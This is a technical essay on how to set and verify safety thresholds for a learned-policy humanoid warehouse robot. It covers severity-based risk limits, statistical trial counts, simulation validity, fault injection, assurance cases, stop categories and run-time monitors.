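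For a robot that makes 960 moves a day, a limit of one unsafe outcome per 1,000 moves allows almost one a day, or about 350 a year, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. That rate is tolerable if the outcome is a tote falling in an empty aisle, but not if it is a broken foot. Verbal labels can mislead in the same way. In Khlaaf's example of a risk rating, harm is "occasional" if its likelihood is between one in 1,000 and one in ten, which for this robot would mean anything from about one to 96 events a day.

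Limits therefore have to differ by severity. Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, separates minor injuries, which usually heal, from serious ones, which usually do not. Near misses and drops with nobody nearby need their own classes because they happen often enough to measure long before anyone gets hurt. The limits below are illustrative.

| Severity class | Example | Limit per move | One robot | 100 robots |
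|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody exposed | Tote falls with no one within reach | 1 in 1,000 | About one a day | 96 a day |
| 2. Near miss | Tote falls beside a worker, no injury | 1 in 100,000 | One every 104 days | About one a day |
| 3. Minor injury | Bruise that heals | 1 in 10 million | One every 29 years | Three or four a year |
| 4. Serious injury or death | Crushed foot, lasting damage | 1 in 1 billion | One every 2,900 years | One every 29 years |

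These classes can fail a robot that a single limit would pass. At the drop rate assumed earlier, one in 1,000 moves, the tote robot just meets the class 1 limit. But if a worker is within reach 2% of the time, one tote in 50,000 falls beside someone, which is twice what class 2 allows. The maker could halve the drop rate or have the robot stand still with its load whenever a worker comes close.

The injury limits also need to be checked against the risk to each person. The robot runs for about three and a half times as many hours as one full-time worker, so several people share the risk. If there is always one of them in the zone, the class 4 limit corresponds to a roughly one in 10,000 chance of serious injury per worker per year. With ten robots in the same zone, the chance is one in 1,000, although every robot still meets its limit. The profile should therefore also limit the number of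 robots in the zone or the risk per worker.

Counting events by class still treats all events within a class as equally severe. Fan and colleagues therefore score how far a run exceeds a limit, from 0 at the limit to 1 at a much more severe level. With a limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 300 N scores 0.5. In their kitchen tests, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the highest average severity. This kind of index helps identify robots whose violations are rare but severe. It can't replace the classes, because a tilted cup and a blow to a worker can both score 1 without being equally harmful.

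The capability threshold is easier to set, because a failed move mostly wastes time. If a worker needs three minutes to deal with each failure, a robot that fails 10% of its moves would take up nearly five hours of someone's day. At a safe-success rate of 99%, the illustrative minimum for this profile, it would take up about half an hour. The profile should set a minimum rather than leave buyers to negotiate one, because each failure also brings a worker into the zone. A robot that fails often therefore exposes people to more risk, even if it never drops anything on them.

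### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

The limit of one serious injury in a billion moves is an invented figure, and a real profile would have to justify the one it chose. One easily explained basis is to require the robot to be at least as safe as a human doing the same work. However, people who carry 15 kg totes all day mainly injure their own backs, whereas a robot that takes over the lifting can injure only other people. Total injuries might therefore fall while the risk to a passing colleague rises. The profile would need to require that neither total harm nor the risk to bystanders increases, and humanoids don't yet have the accident records to test either requirement.

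British safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that whoever creates a risk must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If €200 of foam on the gripper would halve the number of bruises, the maker should fit it even if the robot already meets every numerical limit. This keeps makers under pressure to improve their robots as technology gets cheaper. But the assessor has no fixed pass mark, and the maker, who knows the costs best, can argue that the next improvement is too expensive.

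A fixed rate, such as the ones in the table, is clear and treats all makers alike. But someone has to choose it, and a maker has little reason to do better once the robot has passed. Showing that a robot meets a very low rate may also take an impractical number of trials.

It is probably best to set a fixed risk ceiling for each severity class and require lower risk where that is reasonably practicable. The safety record of human workers could then help check whether the ceiling is sensible. British regulators have long taken a similar approach. They treat a one in 1,000 annual risk of death as about the most a worker should face, and require further reductions where practicable.

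A public authority or sector body should set the ceilings for classes 3 and 4, include workers' representatives in the decision, and publish its reasons. The people who could be seriously injured have the strongest claim to a say in these classes. The maker knows the robot best but gains from lenient limits, and the operator saves money if the robot may work faster. The operator and maker can settle the capability threshold above the minimum and most of class 1, because they pay for the broken totes.

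### Can good performance offset poor safety?

Suppose that an assessor scores the tote robot from 0 to 1 and gives it 0.99 for capability and 0.60 for safety. The average is 0.795, which would pass a threshold of 0.75. A non-compensatory gate prevents this by setting a minimum for safety that no other score can make up for. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, proposes a gated score of this kind, which we can write as

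Ψ = ∏ I(s_g ≥ θ_g) × Σ w_j s_j

Here s_g is the score on a critical dimension g and θ_g is the minimum for it. I equals 1 if the robot reaches the minimum and 0 if it does not. The sum adds the other scores s_j, each weighted by w_j. If the robot misses any minimum, the product is zero and so is the whole score. With a minimum of 0.90 for safety, the robot above would score zero despite its excellent grasping.

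Ando treats safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and the robot's awareness of its operating limits as gates. A dimension is a gate if failing on it could by itself make deployment unacceptable, for example through serious physical harm or an unapproved change to the model. High maintenance costs do not qualify, because they make the robot a worse purchase without making it illegitimate to use. In the tote robot's profile, the limits for classes 2 to 4, the contact limits and the scanner system's performance level should be gates. For class 1, a profile could allow some trade-offs, such as a few more drops in exchange for faster work.

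Gates will reject some useful robots. A robot that narrowly misses one minimum scores zero, just as a dangerous one does, even if it would have spared workers thousands of heavy lifts. Measurement error makes this worse as more gates are added. If each of five independent gates wrongly fails a good robot 10% of the time, 41% of good robots will fail at least one.

A badly chosen limit could exclude every robot. Fan and colleagues found that in one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke at least one limit. The policies may all be needlessly unsafe, or the task may require contact that the limits don't allow.

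This is a good reason to have few gates and to test the limits on real tasks before requiring them. It is a weaker reason to let greater capability make up for lower safety, because the people who gain from a faster robot are mostly not the ones it might injure. A robot that fails a gate can still be useful in other settings. For example, one that drops too many totes beside workers can still work in a fenced cell.

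Makers may also be able to fix the problem without losing much capability. Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 on pairs of its own successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to teach it to prefer the safe one. On average, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

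## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met?

If the tote robot makes 100 test moves without an unsafe outcome, its true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be 3%. A robot with that rate has about a one in 21 chance of completing 100 moves safely. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance how many safe test moves would be convincing.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Let p be the chance of an unsafe outcome on each move. If the moves are independent, the chance of n clean moves in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assessor chooses n so that a robot exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

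(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, an assessor needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1%, the exact formula gives 299 clean trials. If the assessor allows one failure, the number rises to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned policies, uses the same calculation at 90% confidence and gets about 45 clean episodes for a limit of 5%.

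The table below applies the rule to the illustrative limits for the tote robot, which makes 60 moves an hour for 16 hours a day.

| Severity class | Limit per move | Clean moves needed | One robot | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody exposed | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | Half an hour |
| 2. Near miss | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months | Three days |
| 3. Minor injury | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 85 years | 10 months |
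| 4. Serious injury or death | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,500 years | 85 years |

A looser limit for class 4 would not help much. A limit of one serious injury per million hours is about 17 times more lenient than the figure in the table, but showing that robots meet it would still take about 3 million hours without a serious injury, or five years with 100 robots. Trials before approval can show whether classes 1 and 2 meet their thresholds. Class 3 requires data from a large fleet already in operation, and most of the evidence for class 4 has to come from other sources.

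A test that allows no failures also rejects many good robots. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 clean trials. With 3,000 trials, the assessor can allow up to 20 failures at the same confidence, and this robot would pass about 92% of the time. *CORE-RL* notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as a robot's failure rate approaches the limit.

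### Where the sums go wrong

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers rearrange a shelf only after every ten moves, and all ten succeed or fail together. Then 3,000 moves amount to 300 independent trials, which support a limit of one in 100 rather than one in 1,000. Fleets have the same problem, because 100 robots with the same policy may all misjudge the same shiny tote. Testers can reduce this dependence by rearranging the scene for every trial and by spreading trials over different days, robots and warehouses.

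The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's real work. If a worker kneels in the robot's path once in every 10,000 moves, a test of 2,995 ordinary moves has a 74% chance of never including it. The assessor can instead stage the situation with a dummy. If the robot passes 299 such trials without a failure, it probably fails in at most 1% of these encounters, or one in a million moves overall. Showing this through ordinary running would take three million moves without a failure. But staged testing works only if someone has thought to test for kneeling and has a good estimate of how often workers kneel in the robot's path.

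Finally, these calculations apply to one version of the software. A maker that updates its policy every month will never collect five years of evidence about any single version. How much of the old evidence still applies after each update is a question for reassessment.

### What robot studies measure

Robot research usually works with much smaller numbers. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports that tests of vision-language-action models on real robots still use fewer than 25 trials per condition and almost never include confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. Even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

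*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is a much more careful study. The team tested whether training a model on many tasks helps it learn a new one. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy in random order, and before each run they matched the objects to a reference image overlaid on the camera view. Overall, broadly trained models did better than models trained on a single task. On setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained model did better with only 15% of the task's data.

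The team also checked its graders. Other staff reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. Such disagreement hardly matters when comparing policies that succeed about half the time, which is the difficulty the team aimed for. It would be a serious problem for a 1% limit, because grading errors could exceed the rate being measured. A certification trial should therefore use sensors where possible and have two people judge the rest.

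Other studies give up some control to test in more places. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings but had to run two policies in turn without knowing which was which. More than 600 of these comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional testing at a central site.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went much further, collecting 5,699 comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, with up to 30 full-time operators. Without extra training, no system completed more than 13% of its runs in any task category. The team also trained five policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested each policy 25 times per task. π0.5 completed all 25 trials of sweeping with a dustpan on a two-armed robot, but no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid.

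These are among the best tests of robot policies so far, but they would not certify the tote robot even if the results were excellent. The 5,699 comparisons covered 5,699 different tasks. That is ideal for finding out which policy is better in general, but a threshold needs thousands of trials of one system in one domain. The training study also counted a run that an evaluator stopped to prevent damage as an ordinary failure, so its success rates do not separate dangerous runs from harmless ones. The team ended two series of trials entirely for safety, one of them after a single trial.

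Success rates also leave out speed. Arkhangelskiy measured how long each success took and found that the best model was about seven times slower than a person operating the same kind of robot remotely. If the tote robot took seven minutes per move, it could succeed every time and still be useless to the warehouse.

### Can a test stop early?

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that extending an ordinary test after looking at its results invalidates it. If a tester responds to one failure in 299 trials by running another 174 and using the rule for 473, a robot exactly at the 1% limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the tester is also willing to extend to 628 trials after a second failure, it would pass about 9.3% of the time. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while certification still looks feasible, which is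 a sensible way to save money but needs a statistical test designed for it.

Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies using a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 set from earlier trials. The score tends to grow only if the new policy is better. If it isn't, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, partly because it counts partial progress on a task.

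The same idea can test one robot against a limit. For a limit of 1%, the assessor could multiply the score by 0.998/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0.2 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result for a robot that fails 0.2% of the time, divided by its probability for a robot at the limit. The robot passes when its score reaches 20, which takes 373 trials if it never fails, 74 more than under the fixed rule. Each failure adds about 200 trials but does not end the test or require a new one, which seems worth the 74 extra trials. However, no sequential test can reduce the billions of moves for class 4 to a practical number.

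### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover more situations than trials can. An engineer writes equations for how the robot moves, then shows that the controller will keep the robot within a defined set of safe states if it starts in one of them. For example, a proof might show that the tote robot always stops before reaching a worker, provided that the scanner has a certain range, the brakes act within a certain time and the floor gives enough grip.

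*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested such a system on a real robot. A safety shield could override the learned policy when the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. Eighteen runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%, so most of the support for the safety claim has to come from the proof, but the proof left 22.9% of the possible states uncertified.

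A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. If the calculation for the tote robot assumes a dry floor, it is of little use on a wet one. Proofs suit a separate stopping function with a few measurable inputs much better than a policy that has to recognise a worker from a camera image.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers cause failures on purpose and observe how the robot responds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists candidate faults such as biased sensors, wrong timestamps, slow processing, weakened motors, lost network connections, low power and overheating. It recommends measuring whether the robot detects the fault, contains it and moves to an appropriate fallback. A robot that finishes its task with a frozen camera does not pass if it did so without detecting the fault.

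This makes rare failures much faster to study. If the tote robot's camera freezes once in 1,000 hours, one robot would take about ten years to produce 59 freezes naturally. Testers could stage 59 freezes in a few days, at different points in the move and with different loads. If the fallback worked every time, they could be 95% confident that it fails in at most 5% of freezes, or at most once in 20,000 hours. That is one failure in 1.2 million moves, which meets the threshold for class 2 but not for class 3.

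Fault injection covers only the failures that testers can imagine and reproduce, and two faults at once may have effects that neither has alone. For instance, overheating can slow the computer and weaken the motors at the same time. Tests in which a two-legged robot may fall are also expensive, so testers will have to run some in simulation.

### How well does simulation predict real results?

Simulation could supply millions of moves in a few days. Recent measurements suggest it is often good at ranking policies but much less reliable at predicting a robot's failure rate.

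*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a low-cost arm and on a simulated copy of it. The policies ranked in the same order on both, but simulation overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. *DREAM* (2026) also found matching rankings, but its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. An assessor therefore cannot apply the same correction to every simulator.

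Simulators and real robots do not always rank policies the same way either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real results ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Giving the policies a little extra training in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.875. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real trials. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested five trained models in SIMPLER, one of the same three simulators. SIMPLER's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with published results from real robots, which corresponds to ordering eight of the ten possible pairs correctly.

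Sometimes the simulator causes the failure. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found many runs in which a robot correctly placed an object in a container and the simulator then threw it out. The software had detected an overlap of about two centimetres between the object and the container's wall, although they were not touching. The same error could inflate a simulated tote robot's drop rate. A simulator could also make the opposite error and let a tote rest on an edge that a real one would slide off. That would be more dangerous, and it might attract less attention because nothing appears to go wrong.

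Learned simulators, which predict future camera images instead of calculating physics, have also ranked policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena's scores for eight policies with a correlation of 0.989. Google's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to search for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced examples on real robots. Searching for hazards seems the best use of such a simulator, because a hazard confirmed on a real robot is useful no matter how inaccurate the simulator's rates are.

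For safety thresholds, the most important comparison is in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three policies under matched conditions in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 trials of each in both. Across the 12 combinations of policy and condition, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both settings, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, but simulation gave no useful indication of how often they would happen on the real arm. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately and human operators judged the real violations, so better matching might improve the correlation. The result is still a strong reason not to accept a simulated violation rate as proof of a real one.

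This is probably because small physical errors matter more for safety than for success. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a policy on real hardware may still place objects accurately while breaking force limits, or may trigger its safeguards too late. If the simulated gripper is slightly softer than the real one, the tote still reaches the conveyor, but the force on a trapped finger could be quite different.

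An assessor can still combine simulated and real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs some scenes both in simulation and in reality, measures the average difference, and uses it to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of the simulated versions of the paired scenes and 80% of the real ones. If its success rate over thousands of further simulations is 88%, the corrected estimate is 78%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval. In the paper's experiments, it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but gave no reduction when simulation and reality differed too much.

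Cutting a test of 3,000 moves by a quarter is useful, but the same reduction would only shorten five years of fleet operation to a little under four. The reduction would probably be even smaller for rare injuries, because a few hundred paired trials with no injuries provide almost no evidence of how well the simulator predicts injuries.

### Pilots and field data

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends moving in stages from analysis and simulation to controlled physical tests, then to a limited pilot. A robot should advance only if the evidence still supports the claim under the more realistic conditions, and failures in physical tests should be added to the simulation as new scenarios. For the tote robot, a pilot could start in the empty zone, then add workers during quiet hours, and finally run full shifts. Ten robots would make 300,000 moves in about a month, enough to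 test the near-miss limit if workers were present as often as they will be later.

A successful pilot can mislead if the site was unusually tidy or an engineer from the manufacturer was always standing by. Ando therefore treats a single-site pilot and a move to another site as separate phases of testing. He also proposes a standard reporting card that lists the number of trials, the human interventions, the effort needed to set up and calibrate the robot, and anything the testers did not measure. If an engineer straightened 400 totes by hand during the month, for example, the pilot is not evidence that the robot can work without the engineer.

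Field data are the most realistic evidence and eventually the most plentiful. But a year without a recorded injury may only mean that the robots did little work near people, or that workers did not report minor injuries such as bruises. Field reports need to include the number of moves and the time robots spent near workers so that evaluators can calculate an injury rate.

### Scaling evidence with risk

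It would be wasteful to demand as much evidence about the risk of dropping a tote in an empty aisle as about the risk of crushing someone's foot. Drone regulation offers a good model for matching evidence to risk. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). European authorities use it for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need the full certification of a passenger aircraft.

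The operator first uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the risk to people on the ground. Measures such as a parachute can lower this estimate. The operator then estimates the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two estimates together determine a level from I to VI, which sets how robustly the operator must meet each safety objective. The objectives cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and the design of the drone.

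Robustness combines how much safety a measure provides with the level of assurance that it works. For low assurance, the operator can usually declare that it has met the objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check it. Robustness is the lower of the two levels, so an excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration has low robustness.

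A robot profile could adopt this almost directly. The maker of the tote robot might declare its own results for minor class 1 events, submit full trial records for near misses, and have an independent body verify everything that prevents injuries. The maker would need less proof for the same robot in a fenced cell, where nobody is within reach.

SORA grades evidence more by its type and who checks it than by the number of trials, so a profile would have to specify sample sizes. SORA also gives operators a reason to argue for a lower risk level, so the profile should set the main inputs, such as how many people may enter the zone and how much the load weighs, instead of leaving each maker to estimate them.

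### An assurance case for the tote robot

An assurance case must combine these kinds of evidence in one argument. For the invented robot, the top claim could be: "This version of the robot, with this gripper, moves approved totes of up to 15 kg in the marked zone and meets every limit in the profile while trained workers are present." The table outlines a short case with illustrative figures.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
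|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of moves are safe successes | 3,000 randomised moves with no more than 20 exceptions | Test totes may be cleaner than real ones |
| Drops with nobody exposed stay within 1 in 1,000 moves | No more than about 270 drops in a pilot of 300,000 moves | Workers may quietly pick up totes without reporting them |
| Near misses stay within 1 in 100,000 moves | No near misses in the same pilot | Workers may keep further away while the robot is new |
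| The robot refuses work outside its boundary | 59 clean trials each for heavy totes, wet totes and unauthorised orders | Nobody has tested the cases missing from the list |
| Serious injuries stay within 1 in a billion moves | Scanner reliability data, a proof of stopping distance and fault injection | No trial can check the final figure directly |

The last row needs an argument. Suppose that the robot stands still with its load whenever its scanner detects a worker, and that the scanner system has the weakest reliability permitted at performance level d, which is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or one in 60 million moves. To stay within one serious injury in a billion moves, no more than about one in 17 of these failures can cause a serious injury, even if nothing else causes any.

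If the operator tests the scanner at the start of each day, a failure can go undetected for at most 960 moves. If a worker is within reach 2% of the time, about 19 of those moves would be risky. At one drop per 1,000 moves, the chance of a tote falling beside someone before the next test is about 2%, below one in 17 (about 6%). But the robot might also walk into a worker or fall on one during those 19 moves, so nobody should accept the case without separate evidence about both risks.

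Several parts of the case depend on the 2% figure. If a new shift pattern doubles the time workers spend near the robot, the case for both the near-miss limit and the injury limit weakens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for such shared assumptions. The operator should measure the figure continuously instead of assuming it once.

### Who should run the tests?

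The maker knows the robot best and can run trials most cheaply, but it also chooses which trials to run and which to report. If a robot's failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit, each attempt to complete 299 trials without a failure has a 5% chance of success. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 51%. The maker should therefore register each test before starting it and disclose every result, including results from tests it stopped early.

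Choosing the test scenarios gives the maker at least as much influence as choosing which results to report. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, independent evaluation matters most when developers select the scenarios or interpret unclear criteria for success. An assessor could recreate a random sample of orders from the warehouse's records and add trials for rare hazards. This test would also be more representative than one based on a list written by either side.

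Public tests lose value as developers train for them. Hickok cites studies of LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, in which policies that scored above 90% fell below 30%, or even to zero, after modest changes to the scenes. In response, Hickok keeps 37 of the 138 objects in *SO-101 Bench* private. An assessor of warehouse robots could likewise keep some totes, floor markings and obstacles hidden from makers until the test.

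Physical tests are harder to keep secret than simulated ones because the robot films the test with its own cameras. If the recordings go back to the maker, it can train its next model on the hidden totes. The test laboratory should hold the recordings until it retires those objects, and before then release only what the maker needs to investigate a failure. It should also limit how often a maker can retake the test, since a maker can learn about the test from repeated scores alone.

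Independent laboratories must also get the same result from the same robot. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results from test setups that different people built independently using standard parts, which is encouraging for simple tabletop tasks. Nobody has shown the same for a walking robot with a heavy load.

Having an independent laboratory repeat every trial would be too expensive. The maker can reasonably run the simulations and most of the 3,000 basic moves, with automatic logs that the assessor can inspect. The assessor should choose the scenarios, run the hidden tests and witness the fault injection. The warehouse operator should count near misses during the pilot, but it too may prefer a low number if it has already paid for the robots, so workers should be able to report near misses directly to the assessor.

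## What must the robot do when its learned policy fails?

Tests can show how often the tote robot's policy fails, but a profile must also specify what the robot does in the second or two after a failure. Most machines can stop and cut the power, but a two-legged robot carrying a full tote would fall over if it did that.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

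- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to a standstill, then removes the power.
- Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on, so that the motors hold it in position.

An ordinary robot arm may use all three stop categories. Universal Robots, which makes light industrial arms, uses category 0 when an arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop button, and category 2 for protective stops, such as when someone steps into a monitored area.

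### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Engineers like to cut the power because so little can go wrong. Once the power is off, the machine needs no software, sensors or electricity to stay safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design in which two heavy-duty switches disconnect a machine's motors. The whole chain, from the emergency stop button to the switches, should fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours, which is good enough for performance level e, the strictest.

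A humanoid on its feet, by contrast, is safe only while its balance controller works. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap". Because of this gap, one safety device created a new hazard. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's humanoid, Digit, once relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if it lost communication with that controller. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid weighing more than 60 kg could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

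Going limp or freezing can also be unsafe when a robot balances easily. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot supporting a person and one holding a hot or fragile object. If a care robot goes limp while lifting a patient, it drops them, and if it freezes, it leaves them hanging in the air.

The fastest stop is not always the safest. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard can knock a humanoid over. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on when the stop command arrives, and a profile has to use the longest time.

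### Choosing a minimum-risk condition

The right minimum-risk condition depends on what the robot is doing when something fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stable support, controlled retreat, safe unloading, reduced force and transfer to a person as alternatives to stopping. The table applies these to possible situations.

| Situation | Minimum-risk condition | Remaining risk |
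|---|---|---|
| A worker walks towards the robot | Stable stance with both feet on the floor | The balance controller fails |
| A fault lasts, or a worker stays nearby | Controlled sit or kneel, then power off | The legs pinch someone on the way down |
| The robot is holding a tote | Load set down, then kneel | The nearest surface is full |
| The robot has pressed someone against a shelf | Reduced force, then a slow retreat | Someone is standing behind it |
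| A care robot is supporting a patient | Steady support until a carer takes over | The motors overheat before help comes |

A stable stance is usually the quickest to reach, but it isn't a good position to wait in. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's newest model, Digit 5, has a 90-minute battery. A robot that stands while waiting for help will eventually fall over unless it sits down.

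Kneeling takes longer, but the robot can then switch off its motors with little or no fall, which completes a true category 1 stop. Digit 5 can stop or sit to avoid a collision, and *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A profile should allow the tote robot to stand while a worker passes, but require it to set down its load and kneel if the problem continues.

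### A simple controller that overrides the policy

When engineers cannot fully check a complex controller, they can let it do the normal work and have a simpler, separately verified controller take over when a limit is near. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. The complex controller can be an unverified learned policy because the safety argument does not depend on it behaving well.

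The arrangement works in four steps.

Separate sensors measure a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest person, walking speed, tilt and grip force. They should share as little as possible with the policy, because a frozen image from a shared camera can make both wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that seemingly independent sensors may share a clock, a processor or a power supply.

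**Decide.** A monitor compares the measurements with limits that leave enough time for the fallback to work. Take a wheeled robot approaching a wall at speed v. If the monitor checks every t seconds, the brakes respond after r seconds and then slow the robot at a rate a, the monitor must switch when the remaining distance falls to

v(t + r) + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s, a response time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², can need up to 0.55 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until the wall was 0.4 metres away would detect the danger correctly, but too late to prevent a collision.

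The robot switches control of its motors to the simple controller. The policy must not be able to override this controller, and any queued movement commands must expire.

The robot stays in its minimum-risk condition until someone has dealt with the cause of the failure. In Ding and colleagues' cell, an operator has to acknowledge every stop before work resumes, even if the person who caused it has already left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each attempt to regrasp a tote adds wear and contact.

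If the sensors, the braking model and the fallback are all sound, this design can keep a robot within its limits whatever the policy does. But the guarantee covers only quantities that the monitor measures. Suppose the conveyor is full and the policy starts setting totes down in front of a fire exit. If the robot walks slowly, grips gently and stays away from everyone, the monitor will not intervene. Task permissions and supervision have to catch an unsafe goal like this.

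Walking robots pose a more basic difficulty, because Simplex assumes that a simple, verified fallback exists. Ding and colleagues tested how far established methods could go with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. They used a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller, all of which an assessor can evaluate under existing standards. The stop command then went to an ordinary computer on the robot, which passed it to the manufacturer's balance controller. Nobody has established a failure rate for that computer or the balance controller, so the team does not claim that the complete system is certified.

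For now, a profile can require a verified trigger for the tote robot's fallback, but it must rely on extensive testing to show that the robot will stay upright. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing industrial robots, may eventually provide a better method.

### How far away must people be?

The robot needs to start stopping while a worker is still far enough away. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this protective separation distance, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved it into a binding annex. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines its terms, which combine as

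S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the worker's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the worker. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. S_s is how far it travels while stopping. C allows for a body part that reaches past the sensor before it is detected, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

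*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed while it reacts and then brakes at a constant rate, so S_s = v_r T_s/2. The table uses the same assumption, with a worker approaching at 1.6 m/s and a robot that walks at 1 m/s and reacts in 0.2 s. The robot's figures are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | Stop in 0.5 s | Stable stance in 1.5 s |
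|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m | 1.6 × 1.7 = 2.72 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| Robot's movement while stopping | 1 × 0.5/2 = 0.25 m | 1 × 1.5/2 = 0.75 m |
| Total before allowances | 1.57 m | 3.67 m |

One extra second adds more than two metres to the distance. The allowances are added to that, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses a total of 0.12 metres for a small arm with precise hand sensing. Adding the same amount would bring the tote robot's distance to about 3.8 metres. A scanner near the floor would need a larger allowance, because it detects a worker's legs but not an outstretched arm.

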